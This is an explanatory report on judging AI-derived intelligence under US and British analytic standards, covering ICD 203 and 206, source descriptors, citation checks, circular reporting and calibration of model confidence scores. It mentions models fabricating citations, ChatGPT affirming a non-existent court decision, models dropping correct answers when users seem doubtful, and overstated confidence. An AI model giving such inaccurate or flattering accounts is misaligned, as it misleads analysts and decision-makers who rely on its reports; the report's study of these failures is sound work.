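# Evaluating AI-derived intelligence: confidence levels, error rates and bias in analytic models

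## What counts as AI-derived intelligence, and what do analytic standards require?

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign states, armed groups and other threats, and their analysts work out what it means for the people who must act on it. Agencies have long collected more than their analysts can process. Satellites photograph more ground than anyone can look at, and intercepted calls arrive in more languages than a unit can hire speakers for. Agencies have therefore given parts of the work to machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its output ranges from a box drawn around a suspected missile launcher to a draft paragraph for a minister.

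AI-derived intelligence is a finding that AI wholly or partly produced. The British term is "AI-enriched intelligence", which *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) defines to include large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and other machine learning. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study.

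The word "partly" makes the definition very wide. An assessment written entirely by a human still counts if one paragraph rests on a machine-translated phone call. A large share of intelligence probably qualifies already, and readers can learn almost nothing from the label alone about how far to trust a finding. Hughes and colleagues recommended official guidance on when an assessment should mention AI to its reader. It helps more to know what kind of output the model produced, because mislabelling a truck and getting a forecast wrong are errors with different causes that need different checks.

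### Four kinds of output

A detection or classification labels something, such as a patch of an image as a truck or a voice as a known speaker's. The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to military imagery. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, credits it with changing the economics of imagery support to troops. Detectors can miss real targets or flag things that are not targets. Because each answer is either right or wrong, a tester can count both kinds of error on images whose contents are known. The measured error rates may not hold when the images in use differ from the test images because of snow, camouflage netting or a deliberate decoy. A classifier with a fixed list of labels will also give an unfamiliar vehicle one of those labels, even if none fits.

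Rankings put material in order of interest, and links assert that two records belong to the same person, network or event. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, uses language technology to triage millions of intercepted communications so that its analysts can concentrate on the relevant ones. The serious error in ranking is usually invisible. An analyst who reads the top two hundred messages will notice and discard the irrelevant ones, but nobody will notice an important message ranked forty-thousandth unless someone regularly samples the discarded messages. Ranks are also only relative. The software will always put someone at the top of a list of ten thousand travellers, and that person may be entirely innocent. The damage from false links builds up slowly. If two men whose names look alike in transliteration end up in one file, every later report on either man makes the composite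 look more alarming.

Summaries and translations put existing material into new words. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarize open-source reporting and lets analysts question the material through a chatbot, and the NSA's software translates from more than 90 languages. A summary can omit the most important line or add something that no source reported. It can also drop a qualifier, so that "a shopkeeper says the general has left the capital" becomes "the general has left the capital". A summary with these errors can read as fluently as an accurate one. Summaries are harder to score than detections because a document can have many acceptable summaries, and the only real check is for someone to go back to the original. If the original report is false, a faithful summary will repeat the error.

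Drafted judgments and forecasts go beyond the material to state what it means or what will happen next. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, had used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with "80% certainty". One correct forecast is little evidence that the 80% was accurate. A forecaster who gives 80% to many events should be wrong about one in five of them, so testing the figure requires a long run of forecasts, including the failures. Judgments also have problems that detections mostly avoid. The truth may emerge years later or never, and some forecasts, such as "tensions will remain high", are too vague to score. A language model can also write persuasive reasoning for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, which makes flaws in the draft harder for a reader to spot.

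In practice, one system's output becomes another's input. A detector finds vehicles, a ranking puts one site at the top, a language model summarises the reporting on that site, and another drafts the judgment. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each step preserves the decisive fact 90% of the time and that the steps fail independently. The finished draft then contains the fact with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about a third of drafts omit it. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but an accuracy figure for one component doesn't apply to the finished product.

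Senior decision-makers already seem to recognise some of the difference between kinds of AI-derived intelligence. Hughes and colleagues ran interviews and focus groups with British officials in 2023 and early 2024, and a tabletop exercise with senior officials. Where no robust assurance process existed, the decision-makers generally had more confidence in AI for identifying events than for working out causes. They also trusted AI findings more when sources that did not depend on AI agreed. These findings describe attitudes and don't show whether the systems were better at identifying events, though by the reasoning above, errors about events seem easier to catch.

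### From Iraq to written standards

The rules that analysts now apply to AI-derived intelligence are older than the technology and came out of a human failure over Iraq. In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or lacked support in it. One claim, about mobile biological weapons laboratories, relied heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. German intelligence handled him, and American analysts could not question him themselves. The estimate presented the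 claim firmly and gave readers little indication of how narrow its support was.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. The act was mainly a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Iraq strengthened the case for written rules on analysis specifically. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence, above the separate agencies, and made the director responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was objective, timely, independent of politics, based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft. Tradecraft here means the methods analysts use to source, reason about and word their judgments.

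Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, turned this into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 on June 21, 2007, according to *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). James Clapper signed the replacement on January 2, 2015. That text, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is still the core of the directive and cites the 2004 act among its legal authorities.

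In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler reported in July 2004 that the government's public dossier on Iraqi weapons went to the outer limits of the available intelligence and did not make clear enough how thin that intelligence was. The government afterwards created the post of professional head for its intelligence analysts. The holder of that post is responsible for the Common Analytical Standards that British assessment bodies now follow.

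Comprehensive coverage is one of the principles in the British standards. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI can find patterns in material that no human team could read, refusing to use it may breach those standards. ICD 203 similarly requires analysis to draw on all available sources. To meet its obligations, an agency therefore has to use AI and account for its weaknesses.

### What ICD 203 requires

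The directive sets five broad standards. Four repeat the act's themes of objectivity, political independence, timeliness and use of all sources. The fifth obliges analysts to follow nine tradecraft standards, under which an analytic product should do the following:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgments;
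3. distinguish underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. be relevant to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments have changed or stayed consistent;
8. make accurate judgments and assessments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

All nine standards apply to a product that draws on AI, whether a person or a machine drafted it. AI puts the most strain on the first, second, third and eighth.

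Under the standard on source quality, analysts should describe whatever affects a source's credibility. The directive's examples include accuracy and completeness, possible deception, the age of the information, and the source's access, motivation and possible bias. Several of these apply fairly easily to a model, since its training data can be old, incomplete or skewed and an adversary can try to deceive it, but motivation is a poor fit. The standard's heading covers data and "methodologies" as well as sources, so on any sensible reading it includes a model that contributed to a judgment. However, it gives no format for describing a model, and some practitioners want the directive amended.

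Analysts should give the causes of uncertainty in a judgment, such as old reporting or a gap in knowledge, explain how the judgment depends on them, and, where appropriate, name indicators that would raise or lower the uncertainty. A hedge or an 87% confidence score from the model is not enough, because neither provides this information.

AI-derived intelligence causes the most confusion over what is information and what is judgment, because a model's inference can look like raw data. For example, an analyst might write, "Imagery shows twelve launchers at the site." If a person counted the launchers in the image, that is reporting, subject to human error. If a detector counted them and nobody checked, the sentence depends on an assumption that few readers would notice, which is that the detector works on this terrain, at this resolution and against this adversary's camouflage. Under ICD 203,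 analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument, and explain what follows if it proves wrong.

Under ICD 203's accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and they should state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough that someone can later check them. But the directive sets no maximum error rate for a source, method or analyst. Most of its nine standards concern how a product presents its reasoning, and a paper can meet those and still be wrong. The lack of an error limit was tolerable for human analysis, where error rates were hard to measure anyway, but a detector that makes a million decisions a week needs one, and someone has to set it from outside the directive.

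Agencies judge finished work against these rules and act on the results. In February 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). President Trump's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and an internal review under the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence. Although the episode did not involve AI, it shows that applying the standards also takes judgment and that who reviews the work matters.

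The directive has changed a little since 2015. An amendment of December 2022 put the ODNI ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicisation, in charge of a network of ombuds across the agencies. Another amendment requires agency heads to give analysts annual training in the standards. It is probably the later one, because it appears before the 2022 amendment in ODNI's published file. According to their descriptions, neither amendment changes the nine standards or the probability terms.

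There is no sign that ICD 203 has been replaced. ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it in April 2026. FAS's list of the same name showed no successor in July, but it omits the known amendments and is weak evidence on its own. The FAS list does include a separate directive on artificial intelligence, ICD 505, dated January 17, 2025. ICD 203 itself does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

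### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Two ideas in the uncertainty standard are easy to run together. Likelihood is how probable the analyst judges an event or state of affairs to be. Analytic confidence is how well founded that judgment is, given the sources, assumptions and reasoning behind it, and analysts usually state it as low, moderate or high. An invented example of a likelihood statement:

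> The brigade will probably leave its garrison within ten days.

The analyst might then state confidence in a separate sentence: "We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one satellite image that is eight days old." ODNI forbids combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader who sees "low confidence" next to "probably" may blend the two into a meaning the analyst didn't intend.

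Analysts can judge two events equally likely but hold those judgments with very different levels of confidence. Anyone who has seen the birth statistics can say with high confidence that the chance of the next baby born in a large hospital being a boy is roughly even. An analyst with no information about a secret ballot between two candidates might also answer "roughly even", but with hardly any basis. The Rhombus forecast was loosely worded, because "80% certainty" could refer either to the chance that the invasion would happen or to the company's trust in its own method. The score that a model attaches to an output is a third quantity, and it can't be treated as either likelihood or analytic confidence until someone has tested it.

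For likelihood, ICD 203 offers two parallel sets of words and ties both to percentages:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
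| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should use one set of terms within a product, or add a disclaimer saying that the paired terms mean the same. The scale excludes 0% and 100%, so it has no term for certainty. The bands also vary in width. "Likely" covers 25 points, so two analysts who privately hold 56% and 79% will use the same word. Neighbouring bands share their endpoints, so a forecast of exactly 80% could be called "likely" or "very likely". Software that automatically turns model scores into these words would need a rule for that case, which the directive doesn't provide. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief wants to replace the scale. The three-level confidence scale also has critics.

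### What the CIA disclosed in April 2026

Until recently, the question of how the directive applied to machine-written analysis was hypothetical. On April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis spoke at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year.

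Accounts of the report differ on how much of the work humans did. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), a version of the Defense One story, reports only that the CIA recently used AI to generate it and does not specify the human role. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) also describes it as written without humans. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls the report "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a term that could cover almost any division of work between AI and humans. Defense One, Government Executive and Semafor all paraphrase Ellis on this point instead of quoting him, so "without human involvement" is best treated as a journalist's interpretation until the CIA confirms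 it.

None of these accounts identifies the report's subject, its readers, the model that wrote it or the material the model was given. They also don't establish whether an officer reviewed the report before it went out or whether anyone has since checked its claims against events. Ratcliffe did not mention the report in his June 30 speech, which the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. He promised "smart risks" with AI and said that good intelligence would always need human judgment.

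It is unclear whether the report was even analysis. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog account by someone who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's clandestine service. The directorate recruits and runs human sources, and its reports ordinarily pass on what a source said and leave the assessment to others. Nothing else corroborates the blog's account, but if it is right, the model's task was probably closer to summarising than to judging. ICD 203 governs analytic products, so the nine standards would then apply in full only when an analyst used the report in an assessment.

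The plans for AI "coworkers" clearly concern analysts directly. Ellis said the CIA would build them into all its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Humans would stay in the process, and Defense One quotes Ellis as saying the tool would not "do the thinking for our analysts". He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. According to The Cipher Brief, he also said analysts were already experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, so the agency evidently regards those methods as unfinished.

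Comparing drafts with the standards needs more care than any other part of the plan. A language model could plausibly catch faults in the text, such as a sentence that mixes confidence with likelihood or a "probably" that becomes "very likely" two pages later. But a draft based on Curveball's claims about laboratories could pass every such check, because the fault lay in the source, a man in Germany whom the analysts had never met.

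## How should an analyst treat an AI output as a source?

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive known as ICD 206, governs the endnotes in American intelligence products. It defines a source as anything that contributes to the basis of the analysis, which can include a person, a database record or a tweet. The directive doesn't mention AI, but by that definition a model's output is a source whenever a judgment rests on it.

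### What a citation must tell the reader

Under ICD 206, a source reference citation lets the reader find a source, and gives its originator, identifier, title, date, page number and classification. A source descriptor briefly covers the quality factors listed in ICD 203, to help the reader decide how far to trust the source. For a human source, it might read "a shopkeeper near the barracks, repeating what a customer told him". ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which covers the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and identifies which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

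Analysts should cite the most original source that contains the information in usable form. If a chatbot led an analyst to a cable about a general leaving the capital, the analyst should read and cite the cable. But a claim such as "Most of the 200 reports place the general outside the capital" depends on the model's reading of all 200 rather than on any single report, so the AI output is the source and needs its own citation and descriptor.

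A reader may have trouble finding an AI output again, because running the same prompt won't necessarily reproduce it. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air University paper by an Air Force wing's intelligence staff, points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs. ICD 206 requires the agency to keep a record of sources that change or vanish for at least a year. For products whose judgments apply to a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The directive's examples of such sources include a chat transcript, although the drafters presumably had conversations between people in mind. A useful record of an AI output would include the exact prompt, the full output and the model version.

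### What the open-source standard asks

ODNI signed more specific rules, Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, on December 2, 2024. According to Federal News Network, they replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. ICS 206-01 applies ICD 206 to publicly available information, commercially available information and the open-source intelligence that analysts produce from them. It also applies to all-source analysis, which combines open and secret material, when that analysis uses open sources. The standard covers classification models as well as generative AI.

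According to Pangea Research, the new standard treats AI tools as sources and asks for enough detail that a reader can evaluate what the tool contributed. For a model that identifies objects in imagery, the details include its training data, its accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst applied. For a language model, they include the version, the prompt and any standing instructions from the operator. Ervin Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blog post with a checklist for analysts, adds precision (the share of a system's alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real targets that it finds).

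The standard also requires the citation to give provenance when a commercial provider did not originate the data. It should identify who created or owns the data, where it is stored and what the provider changed. This matters for AI because the provider may have added machine-generated translations or sentiment scores before the analyst saw the material.

The standard's own sample descriptor for generative AI, which the vendor Babel Street reproduces in its blog post *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, is much less detailed than these lists. It names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The accompanying citation would supply a date. From the descriptor alone, a reader can't tell which version of the model was used, whether the National Geographic articles exist or whether anyone looked them up.

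A model that summarises intercepted phone calls falls outside the open-source standard, but ICD 206 and ICD 505, the AI directive, still apply. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable, and design AI so that analysts can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. But the directive doesn't list what an analyst should write about a model, and a watermark doesn't show whether the model summarised the calls correctly. ODNI's archived list of directives carries a notice that the policies are under review, so these duties may change.

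### McMahon's criteria

A descriptor records how an output was produced, but not whether it is fit to use in analysis. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) addresses fitness for use by setting out what a generative tool would have to do to satisfy ICD 203. Gerald McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard, chose two of the nine tradecraft standards, separating information from judgment and analyzing alternatives, because they lend themselves to simple tests. He reports no trial of an actual model, so someone else would have to test his criteria.

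His first criterion is replicability, meaning that the tool cites its source documents and the analyst can recreate the finding from them. The second is fidelity to the source document. The tool must show clearly what it took directly from the record, for instance with quotation marks. The third is that the tool can avoid characterising the facts unless asked.

McMahon illustrates the third with a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way on a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A summary that he drove "evasively" is shorter and may be right, but it replaces three observations with a claim about his intentions. A lost or drunk driver could do the same. An analyst who sees only the summary is unlikely to think of those explanations, because it omits the details that would suggest them. If another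 model then drafts an assessment from the summary, that assessment will present the evasion as fact.

McMahon would allow the tool to interpret evidence. It could list the manoeuvres, state that they may indicate counter-surveillance, and cite a source that describes counter-surveillance driving. The analyst can open that source and decide whether it fits the case. The tool's assumptions have to stay consistent with each other and change with the evidence. If a later report establishes that someone else was driving the car, the finding about the suspect has to change too. The tool also has to offer plausible alternatives, state the assumptions behind them and explain whether their weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis.

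Some of these criteria are much easier to check than others. An analyst can check fidelity by comparing two texts. Assumptions are harder to check, because a language model will list assumptions on request, but they may not be the ones that shaped its answer. McMahon wants tools to meet the explainability principles of NIST, the American standards institute, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. That is difficult to confirm for a language model, but an analyst can do a rough test by changing one assumption in the prompt, such as who was driving, and seeing whether the conclusion changes as it should. The criterion that a judgment should "make sense" will catch few errors, because language models are good at producing plausible text whether or not it is true.

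### Who owns the analysis?

McMahon also wants to amend ICD 203. Generative tools can offer interpretations, which is the analyst's job, and he expects it to become difficult to separate what the tool suggested from what the analyst thinks. He cites studies of office workers in which some did better with AI and others let its judgment replace theirs. His proposed paragraph would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. It would not cover machine learning that processes data before analysts see it, because they often don't know where that happened and couldn't reliably attest to it.

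There is a decent case that the directive needs no amendment, and McMahon makes much of it himself. The duty to describe "methodologies" already covers AI tools. Analysts must also watch for the influence of existing judgments, which arguably include a model's draft. The Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023 (according to the government web page *IC Analytic Standards*), half a year after ChatGPT became public.

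Seven months after McMahon's paper, ICD 505 did much of what he asked for. It made intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable" for analysis derived from AI insights, and required that they be able to challenge and reject what a model recommends. But almost none of the directive applies to a free public chatbot that an analyst uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. It also doesn't require analysts to form an independent judgment, as McMahon's wording would have, so an analyst can skim a machine's draft, sign it, and be accountable for the result without having formed one.

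An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the reform should go further. Under its proposal, the tradecraft standards would cover the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts and the reasons for choosing the model, and agencies would build the standards into the tools. The writer thinks ICD 505 was meant to close this gap but hasn't fully done so.

The proposal to require better records now seems more useful than the proposed ownership clause. Human responsibility is already in writing, but neither ICD 206 nor ICD 505 specifies what to record about a model that has processed classified material. Fixing this may not require amending ICD 203. ICD 206 directs agencies to report new kinds of source that the usual citation elements don't fit, and it allows ODNI to respond with a supplementary standard. ODNI could write one for AI outputs based on classified material, as it did for open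 sources.

### Running a model like a human source

Three former intelligence officers, writing in The Cipher Brief, propose that organisations manage generative AI the way case officers manage human sources. Two of the three once ran articulate, well-placed informants whose reports checked out for months. The informants had also learned what their handlers wanted, and they filled gaps in their information with plausible inference. The officers see the same pattern in language models. They say they are not AI experts, and they present no test of whether their method reduces errors.

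Much of the method for assessing human sources works well for models too. A case officer wants to know how often a source has been right about a particular subject, and an analyst should ask the same about a model, because one that summarises English news reliably may still confuse transliterated Arabic names. The officers would also ask where the model tends to make things up, whether it indicates when it lacks the information to answer, and how old its training data is. They compare a model with an old training cutoff to an informant who has been out of the field for a year.

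They also recommend breaking a large problem into small questions whose answers someone can verify, then asking what assumptions the answer rests on, what would change the conclusion and what the strongest argument against it is. Afterwards, the analyst should write up the session as a case officer writes up a meeting, recording the original question, the exact prompt, the output, which parts have support, the analyst's independent view and what action followed. Someone should later record whether the output proved accurate. The officers think organisations skip this last step most often, which leaves them without a track record for the model.

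A model has an advantage over an informant in that testers can run the same copy on a thousand old questions with known answers before anyone relies on it.

A model differs from a human source in its access. An informant may have been in the room when the general gave the order, whereas a model that summarises a cable has the cable, any other documents its operators supplied and what it learned in training. Training data is more like what a human source has read than like the source's access, the comparison Pangea Research makes. The access that matters is that of the shopkeeper quoted in the cable, so a descriptor that covers only the model leaves out the most important information.

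Cross-questioning a model also yields weaker evidence than cross-questioning a person. An informant who attended a meeting can add details that a case officer can check, and one who is lying has to keep the story consistent. A model can easily generate extra details, and it may abandon a correct answer because the user seems to doubt it. In 2023 a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had given him was real. ChatGPT answered that it was, but the decision did not exist, and by the time this was discovered it had been cited in a court filing.

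The other big difference is that an informant's track record belongs to one person, while a vendor can replace the model behind a product name overnight, leaving the product's old record out of date. ICD 505 requires at least 30 days' notice of expected changes, but only if they could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade an intelligence function. The notice goes to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, and the analyst may never see it. An agency that hosts its own fixed copy of a model avoids much of the problem. Otherwise, analysts should record the version each time they use the model, and testers should repeat their tests whenever it changes.

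### When the citations are wrong

Many systems now try to prevent invented sources with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model then answers from them. Air Force staff discuss such systems on the Air University page and still warn that a language model may fabricate sources, though they give no rate. Invented sources are easy to catch when every document has an identifier, because ordinary software can check whether a cited report exists.

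A citation to a real report that doesn't support the sentence is harder to catch, because someone has to open the report to find the error. Report 31 might concern the general's deputy. It might state that the general planned to leave, when the summary states that he has already left. Or it might repeat report 12, in which case the analyst should cite report 12 instead.

A unit needs to measure its own rate of citation errors. Published rates from news or legal research would be a poor guide, because a classified archive holds different documents, often in other languages and full of abbreviations. The unit could draw citations at random from outputs that analysts used. A reader would check each one and record whether the document exists, whether it supports the whole claim and whether it is the original source. The unit should separately count the sentences that make a factual claim without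 a citation.

Small samples can be falsely reassuring. Suppose an analyst checks 50 citations and finds no errors. If errors are independent, a system that gets 6% of its citations wrong would pass that test about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A product from that system with 20 citations would contain at least one bad one about 70% of the time. So even after a clean test, the analyst should open every citation that supports a key judgment.

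### Two summaries of one cable

Circular reporting happens when one claim arrives through several channels and looks like several claims. Curveball's stories, for example, reached American analysts in many separate reports, all from one man. AI makes this old problem worse because rewording a claim now takes almost no effort.

Suppose one cable reports that the general has left the capital, and two different models include the claim in their summaries. Their agreement is some evidence that the cable contains the claim, which is useful if the analyst can't read the original language, but it is no evidence that the general has left. Even as evidence of what the cable says, it is limited, because two models trained on the same data may mistranslate the same idiom.

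| What agrees | What the agreement supports |
|---|---|
| Two models' summaries of one cable | The cable contains the claim |
| Summaries of two cables from one informant | The informant repeated the claim |
| Two models answering with no documents | The claim is common in text they learned from |
| Summaries of an informant's cable and of an unrelated intercepted call | The claim itself, if both summaries are accurate |

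Using models from different vendors doesn't guarantee independence. The three former officers in The Cipher Brief relay Carnegie Mellon and Stanford research finding that the outputs of different models converge. This is a good reason not to assume that the models' errors are independent, although similar outputs don't prove that the models share factual errors. A website can also publish text written by one model, which a second model then retrieves, so that the analyst sees what looks like a press report confirming the first model's answer.

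An analyst should trace every AI output back to whoever or whatever made the original observation, and count those origins as the sources. Ten summaries that lead back to one shopkeeper count as one source. This count belongs in the source summary statement described in ICD 206, which is supposed to identify meaningful corroboration. How much weight a second origin adds depends on how often each one is wrong.

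### A worked source descriptor

An article from Air University on Air Force writing proposes that any document made with generative AI should disclose the fact, certify that the generated information is accurate unless otherwise noted, and cite each piece of generated text. The disclosure and citations are sensible. A general certificate of accuracy is less helpful, because readers can't tell whether the person who signed it opened every source or read the text through once. The invented descriptor below describes the checks instead:

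> This language-model summary covers field reports on the general's movements from 1 to 28 September 2026. Model L, version 3.2, generated it on 30 September on an agency server without web access. File 114 holds the prompt and full output. The input was 193 machine-translated reports, and nobody has checked the translations. The input excluded everything received after 28 September and 19 handwritten reports that the software could not read. The summary cites 43 reports, 30 of which come from one informant, a shopkeeper with no direct access to the general. An analyst compared all 43 citations with the translated reports and corrected three, including one that had dropped the words "a shopkeeper says". The analyst also read 20 of the 150 uncited reports and found one that mattered.

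This descriptor is long for an endnote, and ICD 206 calls for brevity. The server and file number could be kept in the unit's records instead. The mention of the shopkeeper should stay, because without it a reader would take the 30 reports as a sign of broad agreement.

The omissions should stay as well, since they limit what the analyst can write. Finding one relevant report among 20 uncited ones suggests there are seven or eight among all 150, though the sample is so small that the real number could be one or around thirty. The summary therefore can't support "no report places the general in the capital", but it can support "several reports, most of them from one informant without direct access, place the general outside the capital", provided that the translations are right. If the translation software rendered "left office" as "left the capital", all 43 citations could still have passed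 the analyst's check.

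## What does a model's confidence score mean?

Under the American open-source standard, analysts should state the confidence threshold they applied to an imagery detector's output. A reader learns little from an entry such as "we kept detections above 0.8" unless someone has checked how often those detections are right. The score is only the result of a calculation inside the model, though it looks like a probability and the software may label it as one.

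### Where the number comes from

A classifier computes a raw score for every label on its list and then usually converts the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The standard conversion is the softmax function, in which zᵢ is the raw score for label i and pᵢ is the confidence score:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier gives a vehicle raw scores of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". The softmax formula converts these into confidence scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Softmax scores always sum to one, so even a crane, which fits none of the labels, could get 0.936 for "launcher". The result also depends on the scale of the raw scores. Doubling all three would keep the order the same but raise "launcher" to 0.997. Some detectors score each label separately, so their scores don't sum to one, but those scores aren't necessarily the chance of being right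 either.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use the softmax function to give every possible next token a probability. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) multiplied the token probabilities in each part of an answer to get a score for that part. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token name scores 0.86 and a six-token name scores 0.74, even if the model is equally reliable on both. More fundamentally, token probabilities measure how likely text is to come next, so a model can give a familiar false claim a higher probability than a true but less familiar one.

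Another way to get a score is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, count how many further answers contradict a given sentence. If three out of 20 do, the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.85. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning, so that "he left" and "he has gone" count as one answer, and rises as the answers vary more in meaning. Both measure consistency, so both would indicate high confidence even if a model mistranslated "left office" as "left the capital" every time.

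The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Analysts will probably see this kind of score most often, because many vendors hide token probabilities and repeated runs cost money. But the number is generated text. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it.

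The confidence a model states is only weakly related to its internal confidence score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On classification tasks, the average correlation between stated confidence and the internal (softmax) score for individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised the stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the internal score, so an analyst who begins a prompt with praise may get an unjustifiably high number. Internal scores can also be wrong, so the weak correlation doesn't show which measure an analyst should prefer.

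Many small models give almost the same confidence score every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, after training to follow instructions, give near-maximum scores more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models can have a similar problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested several models on questions about images of charts and tables, with 102 scored answers each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. The test was small and Sánchez works for a company in the field, but the results show why a score of 98% from one model can't be compared with the same score from another.

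### Testing a score against the truth

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among all outputs with a score of p, a share p should be correct:

> P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 detections it scores at 0.8 should be real. Calibration is a property of a model on a set of cases, so nobody can confirm it from a single output.

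To test calibration, an evaluator collects outputs whose correct answers are known independently, sorts them into bins by score, and calculates the share correct in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

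Here is an invented test of 500 alerts from a launcher detector:

| Score | Alerts | Correct | Share correct | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 20 points |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 60% | none |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap in the top row. With 140 of 200 alerts correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 63% to 76%, well short of 90%. If the test had included only 20 such alerts, with 14 correct, the interval would have run from about 48% to 85%.

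Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

> ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |average score in bin k − share correct in bin k|

For the 500 alerts, that gives an ECE of (200/500) × 0.20 + (300/500) × 0 = 0.08. All of this error comes from the alerts with a score of 0.9, which analysts are likely to open first and act on. If the detector produced another 1,500 low-scoring alerts with accurate scores, the ECE would fall to 0.02, but the top alerts' scores would still be 20 percentage points too high.

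ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same value. The average score minus the overall share correct shows the direction. For the 500 alerts, this is 0.72 − 0.64, or +0.08, which means the model is overconfident on average.

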